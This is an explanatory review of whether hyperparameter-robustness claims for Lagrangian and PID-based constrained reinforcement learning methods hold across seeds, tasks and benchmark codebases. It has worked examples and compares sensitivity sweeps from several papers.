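# Do hyperparameter robustness claims in safe reinforcement learning hold across seeds, tasks and codebases?

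## Constrained reinforcement learning, the multiplier and the benchmarks

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error while limiting the harm it does. The most common formal version is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to collect reward while keeping a separate cost signal below a limit. Primal-dual, or Lagrangian, methods are a popular family of algorithms for this problem. They turn the cost into a penalty and adjust the weight of that penalty during training. These methods have a reputation for being sensitive to a few hyperparameters, the numbers that the user sets before training. Several research groups have proposed versions that, in their own experiments, work over a wide range of hyperparameter values. Judging these robustness claims requires some knowledge of the algorithms and of the few benchmarks on which most of the testing happens.

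### The constrained problem

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and a simulator answers with a new state, a reward and a cost. The policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network, and training means changing the network's weights. An episode runs from a fresh start to a time limit or a failure. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and its cost is the sum of its per-step costs. Both vary from one episode to the next, so the theory works with their expected values, J_R(π) for the return and J_C(π) for the cost. With d for the cost limit, the problem reads:

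maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. The condition applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 25. Many papers define the condition with discounting, which gives later steps slightly less weight, but drop the discount in practice. For instance, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states the problem with discounting but uses undiscounted episode totals in its algorithm.

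*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for constraints rather than a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, because no one can determine the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. With a constraint, the designer can state a cost limit directly, and the algorithm then has to find the penalty.

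### The Lagrangian and the alternating updates

Primal-dual methods fold the two quantities into one, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the amount of return the agent will give up to reduce cost by one unit. The method searches for the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes this maximum.

Suppose that only two policies exist and that the cost limit d is 25. The reckless policy has a return of 20 and a cost of 50, and the careful one has a return of 12 and a cost of 20. Their Lagrangians are 20 − 25λ and 12 + 5λ. The reckless policy scores higher when λ is below 8/30, or about 0.27, even though it breaks the limit. The careful one scores higher when λ is above that value. The larger of the two scores is lowest, at about 13.3, where the two are equal. An agent that follows the reckless policy in one episode out of six has the same average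 return, and its average cost is exactly 25. So the right multiplier is the one that gives the same score to the policy that breaks the limit and the policy that leaves part of it unused.

In a real task nobody knows where the crossing lies. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. A sweep like that is expensive, which is why most implementations adjust λ as they go. They alternate between two updates:

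1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps, estimate its return and cost, and change the network's weights so as to raise L with λ held fixed. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so in effect this step raises J_R − λJ_C.
2. Compare the estimated cost with d and change λ.

Convergence proofs rely on the multiplier λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

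### Two rules for updating the multiplier

The standard rule is the gradient-ascent update, with a step size η:

λ ← (λ + η(J_C − d))₊

The subscript plus means that a negative result is set to zero. When the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and when the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Stooke and colleagues noticed that this rule is a familiar object in control engineering. It adds up past errors and acts on the total, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to overshoot and oscillate. They replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard device of thermostats and cruise control. At each iteration the PID update computes three quantities: the current excess Δ = J_C − d; the running sum I ← (I + Δ)₊; and the latest rise in cost, ∂ = (J_C − previous J_C)₊. It then sets

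λ ← (K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)₊

where the gains K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the user chooses. The running sum and the previous cost both start at zero.

This example uses three iterations with made-up costs of 40, 30 and 20 and a limit of 25. Gradient ascent starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.01. The PID update has K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01.

| Iteration | Cost | Excess Δ | λ by gradient ascent | Sum I | Rise ∂ | λ by PID |
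|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 0.15 | 15 | 40 | 1.50 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 2.05 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 0.15 | 15 | 0 | −0.50 + 0.15 + 0 < 0, so 0 |

The middle term of the PID sum (0.15, 0.20 and 0.15) is the gradient-ascent multiplier, so setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the older rule with η = K_I. Under gradient ascent, λ is still rising at the second iteration, although the cost is already falling, and at the third a policy below the limit gets the same penalty as the policy that was 15 above it. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so the PID penalty starts high and falls to zero once the cost is under the limit. The 0.40 in the first row appears only because the previous cost starts at zero. The example holds the costs fixed, whereas in training a different λ would lead to a different policy and so to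 different costs.

A large multiplier λ, such as 2.05, can make the policy update too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). In the example, the weight on cost under PID falls from 67% to 41% to zero. Under gradient ascent it stays between 13% and 17%.

The algorithm estimates J_C from the latest batch, and this estimate is noisy. A batch of 20,000 steps holds 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the batch average has a standard error of about 6.7, so a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit can appear to be well above or below it. An error of that size immediately moves the multiplier by 0.67 with K_P = 0.1, compared with 0.07 with η = 0.01. This is presumably why Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative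 terms in their experiments. They reported that PID updates damped the oscillations and made performance less dependent on K_I, which is one of the robustness claims at issue.

### What the user has to choose

Most implementations build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general-purpose algorithm that restrains how far a single update can move the policy. Depending on the software, PPO with gradient ascent on λ is called PPO-Lag or PPOLag, and PPO with PID updates is called CPPO-PID, CPPOPID or PPOPID. The user must set two groups of hyperparameters, those that the constraint adds and those that PPO has even without one. The values below are the ones that *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists for its own implementations.

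| Hyperparameter | Group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial λ | safety | 0.001 |
| Step size η of λ | safety | 0.035 |
| PID gains K_P, K_I, K_D | safety | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 |
| PPO clip (bound on the change in action probabilities that an update rewards) | shared | 0.20 |
| Learning rate of the policy network | shared | 0.0003 |
| Batch size, in steps | shared | 20,000 |
| Discount factor | shared | 0.99 |
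| Hidden layers of the network | shared | 64 and 64 units; 256 and 256 for the four-legged robots |

The cost limit d appears in the same configuration files as the hyperparameters, but it is part of the problem definition, so changing it changes what counts as a good solution.

The groups are not perfectly separate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page lists the initial multiplier, its step size and its optimiser as Lagrangian settings, but puts a separate discount factor for costs and a switch that normalises costs among the ordinary PPO settings. The effect of a step size also depends on the optimiser. The 0.035 in the table is used with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the first change in λ is about 0.035 whether the excess is 5 or 500. For the multi-agent version of PPO-Lag, Ji and colleagues use plain gradient steps with a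 step size of 0.78.

Each safety setting can be too high or too low. According to Ji and colleagues, a high initial λ makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. A large step size makes λ oscillate, and a small one slows convergence. Too high a K_P also causes oscillation, and too high a K_D makes λ jump in response to noise. The OmniSafe developers warn that Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to these choices and need different values for different tasks. Published values vary widely. Spoor and colleagues ran their PID experiments with K_P = 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons.

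### Task suites and algorithm libraries

A task suite supplies the simulated environments, with their rewards and costs, while an algorithm library supplies the training code. The two are easy to confuse because the same groups often publish both under similar names.

OpenAI announced the Safety Gym task suite on 21 November 2019 in *Safety Gym*, with an accompanying paper by Ray and colleagues. The suite has three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (Goal, Button and Push). Each combination of robot and task has two constrained difficulty levels, which makes 18 constrained environments, and there are nine more without constraints for debugging. OpenAI also published a small companion library, safety-starter-agents, which it later stopped maintaining.

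Safety-Gymnasium, from a group at Peking University, is the successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the original tasks on current simulation software and added more robots and tasks, including the velocity tasks. The same paper introduces SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each implemented in a single file.

OmniSafe is only a library, and its users typically run it on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a modular framework with dozens of algorithms, including PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID. The paper first appeared as a preprint from the same university, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2024.

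Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a benchmark suite and algorithm library written in JAX, a programming framework that lets simulation and training run together on a graphics processor. It contains eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels, and reimplementations of seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The team reports training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that simulate on ordinary processors. The navigation and velocity tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium; the others, such as one in which a spider-like robot must keep certain legs off the ground, are new.

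PointGoal1 is a typical navigation task. The Point robot moves on a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, and senses nearby objects through a coarse imitation of lidar. It earns a small reward for approaching a goal circle and a larger one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The robot can drive through circular hazards on the ground, but in the original version each step inside one adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 25 allows the robot to be in hazards for 2.5% of the episode. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO without any constraint reaches a return of 26.3 at a cost of 48.2. PPO-Lag reduces the cost to 37.6, which is still above the limit, and its return is 12.5, about half that of PPO.

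The velocity tasks have no obstacles and penalize excessive speed. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves along a line, earns more reward the faster it runs but incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which |v_x| > v_limit, where v_x is its velocity along the line. Unconstrained PPO breaks the speed limit almost all the time, with a cost of 933 and a return of about 7,000. PPO-Lag reduces the cost to zero, with a return of about 3,000. A cost limit of 25 thus requires a moderate correction in PointGoal1 but a different way of running in HalfCheetah.

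A unit of cost also differs between benchmarks, so the cost limit of 25 that has passed from one to another does not always permit the same amount of unsafe behaviour. Ji and colleagues criticise the all-or-nothing costs of Safety Gym, under which a robot that nudges a fragile vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying. In CRAX, the cost of some hazards increases the further the agent enters them.

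### Seeds and the original protocols

A seed is the number that initialises the random generators of a training run. It determines the network's starting weights, the policy's random choice of actions, the order in which the algorithm processes a batch, and any randomness in the task. Safety Gym tasks have a lot of randomness because the simulator rearranges the hazards and the goal at the start of every episode. Two runs with the same hyperparameters and different seeds therefore gather different experience from the first step and can end with quite different policies. Testing a finished policy over more episodes measures that run more precisely but does not show what another seed would have produced.

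Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment and a cost limit of 25. They trained for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo. They tuned the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm until performance was reasonable, and cautioned that the results do not show the best performance each class can achieve.

The Safety-Gymnasium protocol is less strict as written. Ji and colleagues kept the limit of 25 and evaluated each algorithm over ten iterations. They report "using over 3 seeds" in one comparison and "multiple random seeds" in the main results, so the exact number is unclear. Their tables give averages without a measure of spread. They publish one set of hyperparameter values per algorithm, varying only the network size between robots, and explain what each multiplier setting does but don't describe a search for the values.

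OmniSafe's protocol is explicit enough to copy. The benchmark script in its *On-Policy Algorithms* uses seeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and trains for 10 million steps, again with a limit of 25, and the results include standard deviations. The developers recommend using CPUs rather than GPUs to match the published figures as closely as possible, so fixing the seed does not fully determine a result.

Tomilin and colleagues ran much larger experiments. They trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds at the same limit of 25, tested each final policy over 128 episodes, and swept the hyperparameters of every method. They chose ten seeds after finding that adding runs narrowed their confidence intervals quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that.

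## What a robustness claim says, and which have been made

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "robust" for at least four different properties, and a method can have one without the others. To distinguish them, let P(h, e, s) be the result of one run with setting h, on task e, with seed s. P can be the return, the cost or a score that combines the two, and a claim may hold for one of these measures but not another. Let P̄(h, e) be the average of P(h, e, s) over seeds, and let H be the range of settings the experimenters tried.

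### Four meanings of "robust"

If higher results are better, the four claims are:

- Flatness: on task e, the highest and lowest values of P̄(h, e) over H differ by no more than some small amount ε.
- Acceptability: P̄(h, e) ≥ τ for every h in H, where τ is the lowest result that the user would tolerate.
- Relative robustness: the drop from the highest to the lowest P̄(h, e) is smaller than the same drop for a rival method.
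- Shared setting: there is a single h for which P̄(h, e) is acceptable on every task e.

The table below gives invented average returns for four methods at a low, a middle and a high value of one hyperparameter. Suppose every policy is feasible, so only the return matters, and the user would accept a return of 15.

| Method | Task 1 (low, middle, high) | Task 2 (low, middle, high) | Largest drop | At least 15 throughout? | Settings with at least 15 on both tasks |
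|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 9 | 11, 10, 10 | 1 | no | none |
| B | 24, 20, 16 | 16, 20, 25 | 9 | yes | all |
| C | 22, 16, 8 | 7, 17, 24 | 17 | no | middle |
| D | 26, 12, 4 | 3, 13, 27 | 24 | no | none |

Method A has an almost flat sensitivity curve but does not work at any setting. Method B loses about a third of its return at the wrong end of the range, but all its settings are acceptable. A paper could call C robust relative to D, although C fails at one end of the range on each task. D fails all the tests, but it has the highest return on both tasks for a user who can retune it for each one.

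If a method is acceptable over the same range H on every task, then any h in H is a shared setting. A shared setting can also exist without such a range, as C shows. Relative robustness depends on which rival is chosen and on whether the two methods' ranges are comparable. When the methods have different hyperparameters, there is no obvious rule for matching a tenfold change in one to a tenfold change in the other. All four claims depend on how wide H is, since almost any method's performance looks flat over a narrow enough range.

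### The control argument for a wider range of K_I

The best-known robustness claim for a primal-dual method is Stooke and colleagues' claim for PID updates. They argue that gradient ascent on λ tends to oscillate because it acts as an integral controller. A proportional term damps the oscillation, so training should go well over a wider range of K_I.

For the first step they use an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988, which treats training as a smooth process in continuous time. Let x be the network's weights, f(x) a loss to minimise (the negative of the return) and g(x) the excess cost, which should be zero. With α as the step size of the multiplier, the two updates become

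dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g and dλ/dt = αg

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + A x′ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and the matrix A acts as friction. A larger α makes the spring stiffer but adds no friction, so x can shoot past the constraint and swing back.

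Stooke and colleagues then add a term in proportion to the current excess, which appears in the equation for dλ/dt as a multiple β of the rate of change of g:

dλ/dt = αg + β dg/dt

The equation for x stays the same except that the friction becomes A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces friction. It also doesn't change the solution, because g has stopped changing by the time the system comes to rest.

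In a one-dimensional example, a proportional term with β = 1 makes the value of α above which oscillation occurs 36 times as high. Let f(x) = 0.1(x − 1)² and g(x) = x, so that the reward is highest at x = 1 but the constraint requires x = 0. The equation is then x″ + (0.2 + β)x′ + αx = 0, which oscillates when α is above (0.2 + β)²/4. This threshold is 0.01 without the proportional term and 0.36 with β = 1. The proportional term also helps when α is close to zero. The plain rule then leaves x near 1 for a long time because λ grows slowly. With β = 1, the proportional term quickly brings x down to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, leaving the integral term to remove the rest.

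Other researchers accept the first two steps. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) also describes the plain update as integral control. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats oscillation as a widely recognised problem of methods with a single multiplier and presents PID updates as the remedy.

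The third step does not follow from the mathematics alone. The derivation assumes exact gradients and an equality constraint, but in practice the cost estimate is noisy and the policy is only partly optimised when λ changes. Platt and Barr's convergence result also requires A to be positive definite, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work, so the wider range of K_I is an empirical claim.

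*CSPO* (2026) points out that the PID update reduces oscillation but gives the user more hyperparameters to tune. Besides K_P and K_D, Stooke and colleagues had to choose smoothing constants for both terms (0.95 and 0.9) and the number of iterations over which to measure the rise in cost (15). A method can therefore become less sensitive to K_I while its full setting h includes more hyperparameters.

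### The sweep of K_I

To test the claim, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several powers of ten at K_P values of 0 (plain gradient ascent), 0.25 and 1. They used four Safety Gym tasks, each with its own cost limit: PointGoal1 (25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). Each point on their sensitivity curves is an average over four runs. To show that the algorithm is easy to use, they set the gains by hand instead of using one of the many systematic tuning methods from control engineering.

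Their main outcome is a cost figure of merit, which adds up the excess cost over all training iterations k:

C_FOM = Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)₊

A lower figure of merit is better. With a limit of 25, costs of 40, 30 and 20 give 15 + 5 + 0 = 20. Iterations below the limit do not cancel those above it, so the figure of merit reflects oscillation that would not show in an average. If the cost alternates between 45 and 5 for ten iterations, its average is 25 but the figure of merit is 100, whereas a steady cost of 25 would give zero.

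Stooke and colleagues estimate the figure from the training data, so noise inflates it. If the estimated cost has a standard error of 6.7, as in the earlier example of a 20-episode batch, a policy exactly at the limit still adds about 2.7 to the total per iteration on average. The total also grows with the length of training and the size of the costs, so it is suitable for comparing settings on one task but not for comparing tasks.

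With K_P = 0, raising K_I made the oscillations in cost faster and smaller until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. On DoggoGoal2, adding proportional control reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high while K_I was below 0.1. The cost figure of merit improved on all four tasks for K_I below about 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

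Stooke and colleagues compared three learning curves on DoggoButton1 to find out why a large K_I lowers the return. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. The cost responded quickly, but the agent ended with a lower return, apparently because it kept switching between learning the task and avoiding cost. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the weight was fairly steady, and the agent could work on the reward at every iteration.

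These results support relative robustness in the cost during training, compared with the same algorithm at K_P = 0. The comparison is clean because both versions have the same hyperparameter and the same range. The improvement is concentrated at low K_I, where gradient ascent oscillates most, and the two versions have similar figures of merit at high K_I, so the curve is flatter. A lower figure at every setting would not be enough to show less sensitivity, because a method could halve the figure everywhere and keep the same ratio between its worst and best settings. For DoggoGoal2, the results also give some evidence of acceptability over about three powers of ten, though Stooke and colleagues set no minimum for the return.

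The returns are not flat over the whole range, and the sweep covers only proportional and integral control. Stooke and colleagues state that PID control improved robustness in every environment they tested, but they showed the derivative term's benefits with individual learning curves, not a comparable sweep of K_D. How well four runs per point support the comparison depends on how much results vary between seeds.

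Stooke and colleagues also addressed one obstacle to sharing settings across tasks, which is that reward scales differ. If every reward in a task is ten times larger, the best policy is the same but the right multiplier is ten times larger. In the earlier example with a reckless and a careful policy, the crossing point would move from 0.27 to 2.7, and the initial λ and all three gains would need to be ten times larger. They removed this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖, the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. They tested the correction by scaling rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. On PointGoal1 with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, training was nearly identical at all three scales with the correction and differed dramatically without it. This is good evidence of robustness to reward scale, but the correction does not address differences in robots, hazards and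 noise between real tasks.

### Claims for other ways of controlling the multiplier

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, made a different kind of claim for their algorithm, FOCOPS. The algorithm first works out the best new policy close to the current one, ignoring the limits of the neural network, and then trains the network to imitate it. The ideal policy has the form

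π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp((A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ)

where π_k is the current policy, and A(s, a) and A_C(s, a) estimate how much more reward and cost action a brings in state s than the policy's average action. The notation is confusing here because ν is the cost multiplier and λ is a temperature, which controls how strongly the new policy favours the better actions. FOCOPS updates ν by gradient ascent, but never lets it rise above a cap, ν_max.

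Zhang, Vuong and Ross ran the sensitivity tests on six speed-limit tasks with simulated walking, running and swimming robots, for one million steps each. They varied the cap over 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and infinity, and the temperature over ten values from 0.1 to 5. The cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached. They divided all returns and costs by those of unconstrained PPO, so a normalised cost of about 0.5 meets the limit. They used ten seeds in the main experiments but do not report how many they used in the sensitivity tests.

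"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" reports that removing the cap lowers performance by 0.3% on average compared with the best cap, 2, and that other temperatures perform 7.4% worse on average than the best one, 1.5. It concludes from these figures that FOCOPS is largely insensitive to both settings. The rounded returns in the paper's table imply a loss nearer 1% for removing the cap, which is still small.

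The figure for the temperature needs more care, because it averages over settings as well as tasks. These are some of the normalised returns:

| Temperature | All six tasks | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

At temperatures between 1 and 3, the average return stays within about 4% of the best. At 0.1 it is 27% lower, and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it falls by half. Five of the nine alternatives to 1.5 lie between 1 and 3, so a grid with more values near the ends would have produced a larger average loss from the same algorithm. The best temperature also differs by task. A temperature of 2.5 is better than 1.5 on Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d.

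A robustness claim has to cover both return and cost, as the cap on the multiplier shows. A cap of 1 gives the highest average return, 0.74, but the normalised cost rises to 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer because the multiplier cannot grow large enough to enforce the cost limit. Someone who looked only at return would therefore choose a setting that breaks the constraint.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross ran the same test of the cap on PPO-Lag and on TRPO-Lag, which builds on TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits each policy change explicitly. Removing a cap of 1 reduced the average return from 0.66 to 0.55 for PPO-Lag and from 0.61 to 0.48 for TRPO-Lag. These results support the claim that FOCOPS is relatively robust. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe all three algorithms as not especially sensitive to the cap, so they evidently counted losses of 17% and 21% as low sensitivity.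 They kept the learning rate of ν at 0.01 throughout, so their claim does not cover the multiplier's step size. A flat curve for the cap is also hard to interpret if the multiplier seldom reaches the cap.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that PID updates are themselves fragile. It applies active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), in which an estimator continually estimates what is pushing the controlled quantity off course so that the controller can cancel it. The update has the structure of a PID update, but it follows a target that moves gradually from the initial cost towards the limit, and it calculates one of the quantities that determine the gains from the observed costs.

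If the initial cost is J₀ and is not yet changing, the target at time t is

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t)

The user still sets three numbers, as with an ordinary PID update. The first, c_r, is the speed at which the target tightens. With J₀ = 75 and d = 25, the target at t = 50 is still about 39 for c_r = 0.05, but has practically reached 25 for c_r = 0.25. The other two, k_ap and k_ad, set how strongly λ reacts to the distance from the target and to its rate of change. Together with ω, which is set automatically, they determine the PID gains: K_P = k_ap + ωk_ad, K_I = ωk_ap and K_D = k_ad + ω.

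The experiments use OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25. The main comparison uses five seeds and covers four tasks for each of three robots. Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the sensitivity tests with both PPO and TRPO on RacecarGoal, where a car-like robot has to reach a goal, and CarPush, where it has to push a box to one. They tried five values of c_r from 0.05 to 0.25, and tested k_ap and k_ad at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 each. They do not report how many seeds they used in these sweeps. The next table shows the violation rate (the percentage of training episodes whose cost was above the limit) for each c_r and for the two older updates at a single setting.

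| Algorithm and task | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | PID | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 34 | 33 | 53 | 49 | 63 | 79 | 84 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 34 | 29 | 31 | 41 | 39 | 45 | 87 |
| PPO, CarPush | 45 | 16 | 57 | 12 | 34 | 67 | 46 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 46 | 30 | 35 | 29 | 34 | 38 | 44 |

On RacecarGoal, every tested c_r does better than both older updates, and Zhang and colleagues take this as robustness. Their claim is about the level of the results, and none of the four meanings quite fits it. With PPO, the violation rate nearly doubles between the best and worst c_r, so the curve is not flat. The average training cost is below 25 for the two smallest values of c_r and above 25 for the other three. To show relative robustness, they would have needed to vary the older updates' settings over a comparable range in the same test.

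The advantage is less consistent on CarPush. With TRPO, c_r = 0.05 is worse than both older updates. With PPO, k_ap = 1 raises the violation rate to 86% and the average cost to 48, compared with 35 for PID and 26 for gradient ascent. Also with PPO, the violation rate goes from 16% to 57% and then down to 12% as c_r rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Variation between runs is a more likely cause of that pattern than a smoothly tightening target. Gradient ascent with PPO has a violation rate of 68% in the five-seed comparison but 46% in the sweep, a difference as large as many of those the sweep is meant to detect.

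Some of the reported numbers also conflict. For PPO on RacecarGoal with k_ap = 0.01, the main text gives a violation rate of 20% and the appendix gives 24%. The appendix rows for PPO at the two smaller values of k_ap are identical to the TRPO rows, which suggests a copying error. The sweep tables omit the return, which appears only in plots, so they don't show how much reward each setting gave up for its lower cost.

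Zhang and colleagues also varied K_D in the PID update, using PPO. On CarPush the average cost was 35 at K_D = 1, 47 at 0.1, 35 at 0.01 and 121 at 0.001. They conclude that PID updates are highly sensitive to this gain. The jump to 121 is surprising, because the derivative term is already small at K_D = 0.01. If the cost is 10 above the limit and has just risen by 10, that term adds 0.1 to λ, while the proportional term, with their K_P of 0.1, adds 1. One or two bad runs could explain the jump just as well as the change in K_D could. The test does not contradict the sweep by Stooke and colleagues, which varied K_I and left K_D out.

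### Evidence of sensitivity to the multiplier's learning rate

The clearest contrary finding comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. They built a library, SafeRL-Kit, and used it to compare several safe reinforcement learning methods, including two primal-dual ones. One is an off-policy Lagrangian method, which learns from stored past experience and uses a single multiplier. The other, Feasible Actor-Critic, uses a neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each state. Both methods replace the usual limit on cost averaged over episodes with a stricter one, which requires the expected future cost to stay below a small threshold (0.1 in these experiments). The aim is a final policy that incurs no cost.

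They varied the multiplier's learning rate for the off-policy Lagrangian method on a car task with a speed limit, and for Feasible Actor-Critic on the MetaDrive driving simulator. They found both methods "susceptible" to this choice. The multiplier oscillated and made the learning curves deviate, and a higher learning rate could degrade performance dramatically. The problem was worse for Feasible Actor-Critic. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* offers a possible reason: gradient ascent on a multiplier network's weights does not move the multipliers themselves in the direction of gradient ascent, because the network distorts the step.

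Zhang and colleagues (2022) recommend a learning rate for the multiplier far below that of the policy, and their defaults are 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. They present the sweeps as learning curves without a table, so it is hard to tell how large the loss was at each value. They were also proposing a rival method that uses a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier, and they reported that it was insensitive to the penalty once the penalty was large enough.

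This finding and the earlier claims mostly concern different things, because neither the FOCOPS sweeps nor the ADRC sweeps varied the step size of gradient ascent on the multiplier. Both tested methods use gradient ascent, and Stooke and colleagues had also found that it loses return when the step size is large. The 2022 results do count against any general claim that Lagrangian methods are robust. They also complicate the advice to users, because a very low learning rate avoids the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw, but in the experiments of Stooke and colleagues a low K_I without a proportional term produced the large, slow swings in cost.

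None of the four sets of tests includes a search for one setting that is acceptable across varied tasks. Later comparisons of PID updates in other software are relevant to whether the first result carries over.

| Source and finding | Range | Outcome | Tasks | Runs per setting | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues: proportional control reduces sensitivity to K_I | K_I over several powers of ten; K_P of 0, 0.25 and 1 | excess cost during training; return | 4 Safety Gym tasks | 4 | own code in the rlpyt library |
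| Zhang, Vuong and Ross: FOCOPS is largely insensitive to cap and temperature | ν_max from 1 to infinity; temperature from 0.1 to 5 | return and cost relative to unconstrained PPO | 6 speed-limit tasks | not stated (10 in main runs) | own PyTorch code |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026): ADRC updates beat older ones at most settings | c_r from 0.05 to 0.25; k_ap and k_ad from 0.01 to 1 | violation rate, size of violations and average cost during training | RacecarGoal, CarPush | not stated (5 in main runs) | OmniSafe |
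| Zhang and colleagues (2022): Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate | several learning rates, shown in plots | return or success rate; cost | car with a speed limit, MetaDrive | not stated (5 in main runs) | SafeRL-Kit |

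## How much results vary between seeds

Stooke and colleagues averaged four runs for each point on their sensitivity curves, but no number of runs is given for the other three sets of sweeps. Whether four runs are enough depends on how much results vary between runs with the same setting. If seeds change the result more than settings do, chance alone can make a curve steep or flat.

### Where the variation comes from

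*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) attributes the variation between runs to the network's random starting weights and the data the agent then experiences. In Safety Gym, an agent that reaches the goal by chance in its first episodes has rewards to learn from, while another may spend those episodes in hazards and learn mainly to keep still.

Fixing the seed does not remove all variation. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, in double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A difference that small can eventually change which action the agent chooses, and from then on the two runs produce different data. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility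 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines sources of nondeterminism one at a time, whereas most experiments change the seed and so vary almost all of them at once.

Testing also adds noise. If true results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ_b, and episodes of a single policy vary with a standard deviation of σ_e, then a run's average result over m test episodes has a variance of σ_b² + σ_e²/m. With σ_b = 5 and σ_e = 30, the standard deviation is 8.4 for 20 test episodes and 5.7 for 128, and adding more episodes cannot bring it below 5.

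Primal-dual methods add a feedback loop that could amplify small differences. For example, two runs might both have policies with a true cost of 25, the limit. In their latest batches, the measured cost is 31.7 for the first run and 18.3 for the second, which is an ordinary error for a batch of 20 episodes. The proportional term raises the first run's multiplier and lowers the second's. The first policy then moves towards lower cost and the second towards higher reward, so their next batches come from policies that really are different.

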